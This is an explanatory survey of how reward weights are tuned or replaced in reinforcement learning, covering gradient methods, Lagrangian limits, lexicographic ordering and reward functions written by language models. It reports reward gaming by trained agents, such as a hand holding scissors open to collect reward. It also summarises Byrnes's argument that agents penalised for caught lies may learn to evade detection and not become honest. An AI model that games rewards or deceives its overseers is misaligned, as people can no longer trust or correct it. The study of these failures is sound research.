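Population-based training changes the weights while the agents are learning. It trains a group of agents at once and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes researchers using it to balance shaping rewards in simulated football. Other researchers used it to learn how many points each event in the video game Quake III should be worth, and their agents reached human level at capture the flag.

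### Following the gradient through one update

A black-box search gets one number from each trained agent, its score on the task metric. A gradient method can adjust the weights after every update within a single training run by calculating how a small change in each weight would have affected that metric.

Let θ be the policy's parameters, J the expected return under the task reward, and w the weight on a hint. One update of the agent, with learning rate α, is

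θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the weighted return with respect to θ)

The new parameters depend on w, and the task return depends on the new parameters. The chain rule combines the two:

dJ/dw = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dw

Suppose the delivery robot has a single parameter θ and takes the side corridor with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The task reward is 35 points for a trip through the corridor and 25 for a trip through the main hall. A hint for moving fast gives 4 more points in the hall than in the corridor. The robot starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5, with w = 1 and α = 0.1.

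1. With the hint included, the corridor leads by 10 − 4w = 6 points. The gradient is p(1 − p) × 6 = 1.5, so θ′ = 0.15 and the chance of taking the corridor rises to 54%.
2. Raising w by 1 would have changed θ′ by 0.1 × 0.25 × (−4) = −0.1.
3. Raising θ′ by 1 would raise the task return at a rate of 0.249 × 10 = 2.49 points.
4. The product is about −0.25, so the outer loop lowers w. With a step size of 1, w falls to 0.75.

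The gradient stays negative even after w reaches zero, because the hint still gives more reward in the hall. The weight therefore becomes negative, which turns the hint into a penalty for taking the hall. The weight has moved to a value that helps this robot learn the route faster, so its sign doesn't show that the designer dislikes speed.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis used gradients to learn rewards in 2010, but only for agents that choose actions by looking ahead with a fixed planner. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used the chain rule above to extend the idea to agents that learn. They replaced the hint with a neural network that outputs an extra reward for each situation and action, and trained its parameters the same way as w. Instead of collecting a second batch of experience for step 3, they reused the first and corrected for the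 change in policy.

A2C agents with the learned reward beat ordinary A2C agents in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% in nine of them. But Zheng and colleagues tried six values of one new setting and four of another and reported the best result for each game, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Their test on five simulated bodies is more convincing because they used the same new settings for every body. In that test, the task reward arrived only once every 20 steps, and the learned reward improved PPO's results on four bodies and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

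### A different weight in each state

One weight can't suit a hint that is good advice in one place and bad advice in another. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) let the weight z depend on the state s and the action a:

reward = task reward + z(s, a) × hint(s, a)

Hu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, where the only task reward is −1 when the pole falls. A helpful hint, an extra reward of 0.1 for pushing the pole towards upright, raised PPO from about 170 steps to nearly 200 in one version of the task, and the learned weights stayed positive. They then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 for the same pushes. Agents that simply added this hint to the reward did badly throughout training. Two of their three methods learned negative weights and reached about 180 steps in the other version, close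 to what PPO achieved without any hint.

A reversed hint is an easier test than it may seem, because it contains as much information as the original, and a weight of −1 recovers the original exactly. A test with random hints between −1 and 1 was closer to real bad advice, which is more often irrelevant than perfectly wrong. The new methods still beat the alternatives, but all three reached only about 150 steps in the version where PPO had managed 170 with no hint.

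When the hints were all good or all bad, a single learned weight worked better and faster than a separate weight for each state. Separate weights did best only after the researchers made the hint helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. A designer who has no reason to think a hint's quality varies from state to state should probably start with one weight.

### Differentiating through a finished learner

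The chain rule above looks only one update ahead, so it can miss a weight that helps slowly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead ask how the policy would differ at the end of training. When the learner has converged to θ*, its gradient g is zero. If w changes slightly, θ* has to move until g is zero again, which gives

dθ*/dw = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂g/∂w

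Suppose θ is a single parameter, raising w by 0.1 raises g by 0.02, and each unit of θ lowers g by 0.5. Then θ* has to rise by 0.04. A neural network has far too many parameters to compute the inverse directly, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with a series. The method also assumes that the learner converges.

They tested hints that rewarded the cart for copying either a good policy or a bad one. The highest possible score is 500.

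| How the hint enters the reward | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| As a potential over actions | 9.0 | 500 |

Learning the weights slightly hurt performance when the hint was good but kept a bad hint from ruining it. A missing correction explains the last row more simply than a flaw in potentials does. As in the traffic-signal example, good actions look worse than they are unless the agent adds the potential back before choosing. Without this correction, advice drives the agent away from the actions it was meant to encourage, whether they are good or bad.

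### Raising the weight of whatever is going badly

Weights can also follow a rule instead of a gradient on the final metric. Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, built a tutor for people learning to land a simulated drone. It decides when to help with the controls and whether its feedback should be positive, neutral or negative. Its reward has three terms, for keeping the learner's confidence in line with their skill, keeping their workload suitable, and improving their skill. After every ten landings, the tutor measures how far each objective is from being met, as a loss V, and computes target weights

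target for objective i ∝ exp(κVᵢ)

so the least satisfied objective gets the largest target. The new weights minimize the difference from these targets plus β times the difference from a prior set of weights. The tutor then plans a new policy with them.

In the solution, each new weight is proportional to target^(1/(1+β)) × prior^(β/(1+β)). With β = 1, the targets and the prior have equal influence. Yuh and Jain used β = 0.01, which gives the prior almost no influence.

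In the study, κ is 0.25, which has a large effect on the weights. The confidence and workload losses are squared errors on a 100-point scale. Suppose a learner's confidence is off by 20 points and their workload by 19, so the losses are 400 and 361. If the prior weights are equal, the formula makes the confidence weight about 15,000 times the workload weight. With κ = 0.01, it would be only 1.5 times as large. The weights in the study may have been less extreme, because the program approaches the solution in a limited number of steps. A designer who adopts this rule to avoid choosing three weights still has to choose κ, and a poor choice can leave only one objective with any influence.

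Forty people used the tutor. For 24 of them the same objective had priority after every update, and for the other 16 the priority changed. The people whose weights stressed workload finished with an average score of 934 out of 1,000, compared with 652 for those whose weights stressed skill. The rule stresses skill for people who are landing badly, so this difference doesn't show that stressing workload teaches people better. Nobody trained with fixed weights, so the study can't show whether adapting the weights helped. Most of the groups didn't differ significantly, which would be likely even if the weights had no effect, though Yuh and Jain take it as a sign that people benefited.

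The rule could also fail if the agent cannot meet one of the objectives. The weight on that objective would stay high, and the agent would do worse on the others with no benefit in return. Methods that use Lagrange multipliers carry a similar risk because they raise the weight on a constraint until the agent meets it.

In a broader review of adaptive rewards, Bahrpeyma lists two-level methods as one of twelve families and concludes that no one has established how fast a reward can change before it destabilizes the learner. When the reward keeps changing, an agent's estimates of future reward are always somewhat out of date.

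### Do these methods make the choice of weights matter less?

The best evidence that weights can be learned from the agent's results on the task comes from a simulated two-legged "cheetah". Its reward is forward speed minus a penalty for motor force. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times larger, ordinary agents stopped making progress, while agents with learned weights still learned to run.

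But the outer loop in that test counted only forward movement, so it could ignore the motor penalty, however large. The same was true of Hu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots. Their hint rewarded low motor force, which other researchers had used as a safety limit, and on two of the five robots their methods raised the force. That is the right result if low motor force is only a hint, but if the designer cares about motor wear, the method has removed a term that should have stayed.

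To keep it, the designer has to put motor wear into the metric and decide how much it counts against speed. Any two-level method can find weights that help an agent learn, but the metric has to set how much the things the designer cares about count against each other. Dierkes and colleagues made such a choice when they used the average score minus its standard deviation as a metric, to favour consistent policies. Under that metric, an average of 90 with a deviation of 5 beats an average of 100 with a deviation of 30.

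A flawed metric can therefore make the whole search fail. In one of Faust and colleagues' tasks, where a humanoid has to stand up, the best agent jumped and fell over repeatedly when the metric was the task's standard hand-tuned reward. When the metric was the height reached, the agent rose steadily to just above a kneeling position. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which mostly studies outer loops run by language models, reports worse cases. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

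The learned weights also suit the particular learning algorithm used to find them. Gupta and colleagues present this as an advantage and prove that a flexible enough reward can cancel certain errors built into a learning algorithm. But Booth and colleagues' comparisons of learning algorithms suggest that a team that later switches algorithms may have to repeat the search for weights.

### When every available reward is bad

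An outer loop can only choose among the rewards its terms can express. Suppose two delivery policies have the same expected deliveries, seconds and collisions, but one frightens patients. Both policies will have the same expected reward whatever the weights on those three terms. A metric that counts frightened patients would reveal the problem, but the search still couldn't fix it by changing the weights.

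Byrnes makes a much more serious version of this point about powerful future AI in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The post responds to a proposal to build such AI with reinforcement learning and keep it safe with a reward function that people can adjust. Byrnes imagines a family of reward functions with 100 adjustable parameters, a "100-dimensional snake pit" in which every setting leads to dangerous behaviour. The result will then be dangerous however sophisticated the system for choosing the settings is.

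The logic is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about whether the families of reward functions people use contain a good one. Byrnes thinks that nearly all of them don't, because they compute reward from what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying is then in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, and a capable agent could learn to avoid getting caught without becoming honest. Someone who expects reliable lie detection, or who thinks that agents trained this way will generalize towards honesty, has less reason to agree with Byrnes.

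A more flexible family of rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself. A neural network like the one Zheng and colleagues trained can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of a few terms, and some of them may be good. But the outer loop selects among them using the metric, and if the metric also misses lies that nobody catches, it won't score an honest agent above a careful liar.

Byrnes expects even a good family of reward functions to need tuning, much as people's drives vary in strength and cause trouble when they are too strong or too weak. The right strengths would be hard to predict without experiments, which would have to take place somewhere safer than the real world. But an AI tuned among other AIs might care about them and be indifferent to humans.

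## Can limits or a strict order of priorities replace weights?

A program that searches for weights still needs a metric that specifies how bad a collision is relative to a minute of delay. People often can't give that ratio, but they can say how many collisions or how much delay they will accept. For example, the owner of a walking robot may not know how many metres of progress would make up for a fall, but may be sure that the robot shouldn't fall more than once an hour.

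That limit also keeps its meaning when the rest of the reward changes. A penalty of 50 points per fall matters half as much if the designer doubles the reward for speed, and the designer can't know what fall rate it will produce until a robot has trained on it. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) recommend writing limits as rates, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time", which people can understand without seeing the reward function.

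### How an algorithm finds the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps one reward to maximize and puts limits on other quantities. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, C(π) the expected total of the quantity to limit, and d the limit. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common approach combines the two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

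Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, λd adds the same amount for every policy, so the agent is maximizing an ordinary weighted sum in which C has a weight of −λ. But the algorithm keeps changing λ as the agent learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C(π) − d))

where β is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent is within it. It never goes below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward collisions.

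The delivery robot's first two routes are the main hall, which takes 45 seconds with 0.30 collisions per trip, and the side corridor, which takes 60 seconds with 0.05. The designer replaces the collision penalty with a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip and sets β = 140. We assume the robot finds the best route after every change in λ.

| Round | λ | Best route | Collisions minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
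| 1 | 0 | Hall | 0.20 | 28 |
| 2 | 28 | Hall | 0.20 | 56 |
| 3 | 56 | Hall | 0.20 | 84 |
| 4 | 84 | Corridor | −0.05 | 77 |
| 5 | 77 | Corridor | −0.05 | 70 |
| 6 | 70 | Corridor | −0.05 | 63 |
| 7 | 63 | Corridor | −0.05 | 56 |
| 8 | 56 | Hall | 0.20 | 84 |

From here, rounds 4 to 8 repeat. The multiplier oscillates around 60, the penalty at which the two routes tie, although the designer never chose that number. In each cycle the robot takes the hall once and the corridor four times, which averages exactly 0.1 collisions per trip.

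If the limit were 0.4, the multiplier would stay at zero and the robot would always take the hall. An agent will collide as often as the limit allows when that earns more reward, so a designer who also cares about collisions below the limit should keep a penalty for them in the reward.

### Robots and games trained with limits

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 70 cm humanoid robot to walk under an energy limit. They first tried nine weights for an energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. The lower weights didn't reduce energy use, and the higher ones made the robot fall often. They then set a limit of 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. The simulated robot settled near that limit whether the multiplier's step size was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. On the real robot, walking at about 0.12 m/s, the motors used an average of 1.75 watts, compared with 3.91 watts under a policy trained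 with a penalty.

Huang and colleagues also needed some trial and error to find the limit. They tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and kept the value that best balanced energy use and stability. The limit replaced one weight, while the reward's other 12 terms still had hand-picked weights. A limit in joules is easier to search over than the weight it replaced because its effect on energy use is predictable.

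Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, replaced the entire reward with limits. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs, had to stand up from a random pose. The five kinds of limit covered its final pose, falls, contact between its body and the floor, the speed of its hip joints, and its final tilt. The multipliers on these limits were the only weights. The multiplier for falling levelled off early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The one for tilt rose, then came down once the robot could keep its body level. The real robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried.

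Five handwritten rewards failed on the same task in simulation, while limits on the final pose and on falling were enough. This is fairly weak evidence against weights, since each handwritten reward had only two terms and the researchers don't describe an extensive search for better weights. They also don't claim that no reward could work. The learning algorithm also mattered, because a version of PPO with multipliers failed where theirs succeeded. They add that a goal such as walking as fast as possible still needs a reward because it is hard to express as a limit.

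Roy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that good weights get harder to pick by hand as requirements are added. In their video-game test, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and still did well at reaching the goal. When they added a third requirement, about energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

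Agents with multipliers learned the task under any one of five limits. With all five at once, they obeyed the limits but didn't learn to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding another limit, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. They also let this limit's multiplier raise the weight on the ordinary reward for progress.

Results were less encouraging in an older driving study, *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), which sampled 50 settings each for weighted penalties and for a Lagrangian-style method on a simulated highway. With both methods, cars either drove fast and broke many limits or drove slowly and broke few.

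### Late, oscillating and runaway multipliers

In the delivery example, a designer who stops training after round 8 gets a robot that always takes the hall and collides three times as often as permitted. A smaller β shrinks the swings but slows the first climb. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) suggests damping the swings with a PID update, which also responds to how large the violation is now and how fast it is changing.

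A multiplier that starts at zero also rises only after the agent has broken the limit. That may be acceptable in simulation, but a heavy robot learning in the real world could damage itself. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, therefore set the weights from how close the robot is to its limit. With a single limit on tilt, the rule is

tilt weight = (tilt / limit)², up to a maximum of 1

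speed weight = 1 − tilt weight

At half the permitted tilt, the weights are 0.25 for tilt and 0.75 for speed. At the limit, the weight for speed is zero. The rule uses a cautious estimate of tilt that allows for random exploration.

In simulation, a 60 kg four-legged robot trained this way exceeded its tilt limit of about 11 degrees once in 50,000 time steps, while a multiplier method let it tilt by about 20 degrees. The best fixed penalty was nearly as safe, with three violations in 25,000 steps, but that robot walked at about 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. The paper reports this difference as a 50% gain, but its figures show a doubling. In each of five trials, a real robot learned to walk in about an hour without falling. The method works best when the ideal gait involves almost no tilt, and it didn't guarantee that a simulated one-legged hopper would stay up.

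Limits can also be too strict. Suppose the hospital allows only 0.02 collisions per trip. Neither route meets this limit, so the multiplier keeps climbing. When it reaches 800, a corridor trip earns 100 − 60 − 0.05 × 800 = 0, the same as giving up. Above 800, the robot stays where it is, which meets the limit but delivers nothing.

If no behaviour can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues tested this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground. The multiplier grew until the learning updates became unstable and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the weights to always add up to 1, but the weight on an impossible limit can still make up most of that total.

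Several limits may be achievable separately but too hard to learn together. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of limits from two to five, their humanoid fell sooner and never met the limit on collisions between its own body parts.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose the delivery robot serves two wards and has three daily schedules. The first delivers 10 parcels to ward A and none to ward B, the second does the reverse, and the third delivers 4 to each. With weights a and b for the two wards, the schedules score 10a, 10b and 4a + 4b. The larger of 10a and 10b is at least 5a + 5b, so no positive weights select the third schedule.

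If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between the first two schedules, each ward gets an average of 5 parcels a day instead of the third schedule's 4. A hospital that cares only about long-run averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring the third schedule. The limitation still matters if the robot has to follow one fixed schedule. It also matters if each ward needs medicine every day, because the coin leaves one ward without any each day.

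A limit on the average doesn't solve that problem. If the robot must deliver at least 4 parcels a day to ward B on average, and otherwise maximizes deliveries to ward A, it does best by using the first schedule on 60% of days and the second on 40%. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a limit may have to be random, as with the robot that took the hall on one trip in five. Similarly, a limit of one fall per hour on average allows ten falls in one hour and none in the next nine. A designer who cares about each day has to score each day separately, for instance with a term for the smaller of the two wards' deliveries, which gives the three schedules scores of 0, 0 and 4.

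### Putting objectives in strict order

Sometimes no amount of one thing should make up for another. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How give the example of a robot that should keep off lawns, but never by taking a route over a kerb it can't climb. A weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between the two. If a kerb counts as much as 20 metres of lawn, the robot will correctly cross 10 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but it will choose the kerb over 30 metres of lawn.

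With a lexicographic order, the agent maximizes the first objective and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. Alphabetical order works the same way, where second letters matter only when the first letters match. There is no exchange rate between the objectives, so no gain on the second can make up for a loss on the first.

Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so in practice the second objective would hardly ever count. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow some slack ε. Of the policies that remain after the earlier objectives, they keep each policy π for which

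(best achievable Jᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ

and then move on to objective i + 1. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) shows why slack helps, using an agent that should first avoid breaking rules and then earn reward. One action scores 0 on rules and 10 on reward, another scores −0.2 and 15, and a third scores −1 and 20. A strict order picks the first action. With a slack of 0.5, the agent picks the second and gains 5 points for a very small risk.

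If the agent uses this slack at every step, the losses add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the long run the total loss on the first objective is at most ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the slack. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20 points.

Slack can also be equivalent to a limit. If the delivery robot's first objective is to avoid collisions, a strict order keeps it parked forever. A slack of 0.1 collisions per trip lets it use the corridor, as a limit of 0.1 would, because the lowest achievable number is zero. The two differ when nobody knows how safe the robot can be. A fixed limit might then be impossible to meet, but slack can always be met because it is measured from the best achievable result. The algorithm can still use multipliers to enforce the slack.

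An order also settles what to do when requirements conflict. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the policy in the direction closest to the one the lowest priority favours, without making any higher priority worse. Suppose a policy has two parameters and safety ranks above speed. Speed favours the change (−1, 1), but safety improves when the first parameter rises. The full change would reduce safety, so the method makes the change (0, 1) instead. The researchers tested it only on a simple navigation task.

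Jia and How's method for steering trained robots ranks preferences by priority. Each adjustment follows the lower-priority preference and adds only as much correction as the higher-priority one requires. In the route-following test, the best fixed weight changed with the step size, while the ordered method kept the same setting throughout.

| Step size | Success, ordered method | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 1 |
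|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 32 | 75% | 73.3% | 55.6% |

Jia and How found that tuning hardly mattered for the ordered method, but they don't claim a significant advantage in average success over a well-tuned weighted sum. In a separate sweep, the ordered method had full success at every setting from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum had it only at a weight of 1.

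The order helped more in 60 simulated deliveries, where the amount of lawn varied greatly between trips. The ordered method averaged 2.6 metres on lawn per trip, compared with 6.3 to 6.8 metres for three tuned weightings. It reached the goal in 56 trips, compared with about 50 for the weightings. Its routes were about 9 metres longer on average because reaching the goal quickly ranked below both other priorities.

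### Choosing after training

A designer can also train several policies with different weights and let people choose among the results. The hospital could compare the trip times and collision rates of a robot that uses the hall and one that uses the corridor, and choose between them without discussing weights.

Researchers who do this try to cover the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Qiu and colleagues point out that covering it densely takes a lot of computation because it means training again for each set of weights. A set built from weighted sums also leaves out the schedule that delivers 4 parcels to each ward. Training a single model that takes the desired result as an input can save computation. Roy (2024) applied this approach to designing drug molecules in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

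### Who sets the limit?

Huang and colleagues set their energy limit to the lowest they found at which the robot still walked reliably, and took a second limit, on gait symmetry, from a policy trained with penalties. This method is sensible for saving energy, but a safety limit should depend on what the people around the robot will accept rather than on what the robot can manage. Those people, or someone responsible for them, are better placed than the engineer to set it. They may also want to change it later, and *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a controller for legged robots that can run with different limits from those used in training.

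Whoever sets the limit can check it against the multiplier. In the corridor example, the multiplier stays near 60, so a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip makes the robot spend about 60 extra seconds for each collision it avoids. If a typical collision takes ten minutes of staff time, the limit is too loose.

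## Can language models write reward terms and set their weights?

Energy limits and priority orders still apply to quantities that a person chose to measure. A language model can also choose these quantities. Given a simulator's code and a sentence describing the task, it can write a whole reward function, including its terms and weights, as a short program.

### One round of the loop

Eureka, a system that appeared in 2023, set the pattern that most later systems follow:

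1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one.
3. It scores the trained agents on a task metric, such as success rate, and keeps the reward whose agent did best.
4. It shows the model that reward, along with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and asks for improved versions.

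This is the usual process of trial and error, with a language model replacing the designer. It is also a two-level search like those that tune weights, but the outer loop can change the terms as well.

*A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, with terms such as "reach", "press" and "center", and all eight ran without errors. After a million training steps on each, the agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded. A designer who gave the model the same instructions but asked for only one reward could have got either. Recording each term's value during training helps with revising the reward. For instance, if the "reach" term rises while the "press" term stays at zero, the arm is probably hovering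 beside the button.

### Which versions of the loop work best?

Eureka has had many successors, but their developers tested them with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. The BIRD benchmark implements 14 published methods as settings of one program, so they differ only in their design choices. Its creators compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and five of the six methods trained 40 agents per search, eight in each of five rounds.

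REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards side by side instead of refining only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. The sixth, CARD, writes one reward per round and used about a tenth as much training as the others. It did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

The BIRD researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

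- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- judging each reward by the agent saved when its return under that reward was highest, instead of by the final agent.

With 30 tests at the 95% confidence level, about one choice could look helpful by chance, so perhaps three of these effects are real. Most of the other choices, including many the researchers had proposed themselves, made little difference or gave unclear results.

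The researchers also built two simple recipes. Starting from an existing method, they tried 24 variations on four tasks and stopped when one raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points. This recipe, ERA-U, never uses the benchmark's score during the search. The second, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, though ERA-U had no clear lead over REvolve. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out the development tasks. Older methods had the highest average on 7 of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

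### What do later rounds change?

Most of the gains came early, probably because later rounds mostly retuned the weights. The BIRD researchers checked this with a distance between rewards that ignores overall scale and potential-based shaping. A distance of zero means two rewards have the same best policies. On the robot-arm tasks, rewards from three of the four methods measured were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision didn't bring them closer. The distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

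This means the model was adjusting its first-round design rather than moving towards a single correct reward. That isn't necessarily a failure, since rewards closer to the benchmark's didn't produce better agents.

Revision helps most on hard tasks. The researchers kept the total at 16 rewards and varied the number of rounds used to write them. On seven of ten tasks, the number of rounds hardly mattered. On the other three, including picking up and placing an object, writing all 16 at once did worst.

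### Are the terms or the weights at fault?

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write rewards, including the weights, for a racing agent. They described the goal only as winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that races better than top human players and has a reward that experts refined over a long period.

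The language model's 200 reward functions all included sensible terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, as Sophy's does. But 55% of them also rewarded driving near the centre line, the same kind of hint that made another racing car miss the best line.

Ma and colleagues then used the reward from their best run as a reference and adjusted the weights of the other rewards until each one correlated as closely as possible with it on a fixed set of laps. The average correlation rose to nearly 1. The rewards therefore contained much the same information, and much of the difference between good and bad ones came from their weights.

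They retrained agents on the adjusted rewards from two poor runs to see whether better weights were enough. One agent improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more, even though its reward matched the reference almost perfectly.

Correlation can miss an important difference between rewards when that difference depends on rare events. Suppose the progress reward has a standard deviation of 1 point across steps, and one step in 1,000 contains a collision. Cutting the collision penalty from 10 points to 5 produces a reward that still has a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and removing the penalty only lowers the correlation to 0.95. An agent could behave very differently under these three rewards. The method also needs a good reward to copy, so it can show that weights are wrong but can't find the right ones for a new task.

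### Who should set the weights?

A numerical optimiser can set the weights instead of the language model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* that language models can choose terms that suit a task but are worse than specialised algorithms at finding good numbers. In their system, URDP, a language model writes the terms, then Bayesian optimisation searches for the weights. Faust and colleagues used the same method with hand-written terms.

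Testing each set of weights takes a training run, so URDP is designed to avoid wasted runs. It samples many rewards from a language model and counts how often each term appears. If 12 of 16 rewards contain a matching term, the term's uncertainty is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. URDP discards rewards that have the same terms as another candidate, and devotes more of the weight search to rewards with unusual terms because these may contain a new idea. The paper reports better rewards with less computation than earlier systems on 35 tasks. It also reports that the optimiser found better weights than a language model did.

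Newer models may be better with numbers, and fitting weights separately doesn't always help. R* has the model write programs that compare pieces of behaviour, then fits the weights to those comparisons. In BIRD's comparison, it didn't consistently beat methods that let the model choose the weights.

Another answer is to let the model choose, but within strict rules. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, do this for robot arms that perform tasks in several stages, such as hanging a cup by its handle. The model builds each stage from a library of requirements, such as reaching a point or holding an object. A planner tests these in simulation before any reinforcement learning begins. Each requirement then becomes a cost c, from 0 when the robot meets it exactly to almost 1 when the robot is far off. The score for a stage is

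score = 1 − (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Weights start at 1, and the model adjusts them according to each term's role. A term for holding a pose in open space usually stays between 1 and 1.5, while a term whose failure would ruin the whole stage, such as keeping hold of a thin object, can go up to 3. The score is one minus the weighted average of the costs. If the cost is 0.6 for grip and 0.2 for position, equal weights give a score of 0.6, and raising the grip weight to 3 lowers it to 0.5. Doubling both weights doesn't change the score, so the prompt includes a warning against raising every important weight at once.

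The agent earns progress reward only when it beats its best score so far in the stage, so it can't collect more by moving back and forth. In a second pass, the language model is given the places where a policy trained by imitation gets stuck, and it can change each weight by at most a factor of two. It can't change the terms or the test for success.

The full system succeeded in 82% of attempts across nine tasks, but agents that learned from its reward without first imitating successful runs never succeeded. They often turned the gripper to the right angle while moving away from the target, so one group of terms could still dominate even though no single cost could exceed 1. When Wang and colleagues kept the imitation stage but used a sparse reward, success fell to 36%. The reward was therefore useful once the agent had a good starting point. These comparisons change the whole reward, so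 they don't show how much the role-based weights contributed.

### How often do generated rewards fail?

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted two kinds of failure on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands.

| System | Rewards that gave no useful signal | Rewards that agents gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In the first kind of failure, both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. In the second, the agent earned a high reward while failing the task. For example, one reward included a term for how far a pair of scissors was open, and the agent held them slightly open to keep collecting reward from that term. Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards failed in one of these ways. URDP's rewards failed less often, though two of the researchers who counted the failures had also built URDP.

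If the loop ranks rewards by success rate, it will discard most of these failures, and the main harm is wasted training. But it won't detect reward gaming if the success metric has the same flaw as the reward.

The paper's remedy is to measure which terms affect success before writing a reward for a new task. The researchers took terms that Eureka and URDP had generated for 14 tasks, trained agents with many random sets of weights, and recorded how well each agent did. From these results, they estimated a graph of the causes and effects that lead to the task score. They then had a language model write rewards for six new tasks, telling it to give zero weight to any term with no path to the score and to use the estimated effects to guide the other weights.

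Success on the new tasks averaged 85% with no rounds of revision. When the model inferred the graph from the task description instead, success fell to 9%. The measurements were therefore much more useful than the model's predictions about which terms mattered. The method saves work on new tasks, but only after a lot of work to train the agents on the first 14.

The rule about zero weights can also remove a term that the designer cares about, such as a penalty for motor wear, if the score doesn't include it. Applying the rule only to hints would be safer.

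### Judging behaviour from images

Success rates don't show how an agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal. Rewards from Eureka led the humanoid to throw the package instead, which still counts as success.

The RDA system uses a model that can read images to divide the instruction into subtasks, watch the trained agent, and score each subtask from 0 to 1 with an explanation. In one round, the humanoid pushed the box with its torso. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box 0.5 and noted that the contact was weak. It then rewrote the reward to multiply the term for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. With contact values of 0.8 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, and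 a forward term of 0.9, the humanoid now earns only 0.09 for pushing. If the model had only raised the weight on hand contact, the humanoid could still have given up contact for speed.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than Eureka but completed the task slightly less often.

| System | Following the instruction (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.70 | 42% |
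| Eureka | 0.47 | 52% |

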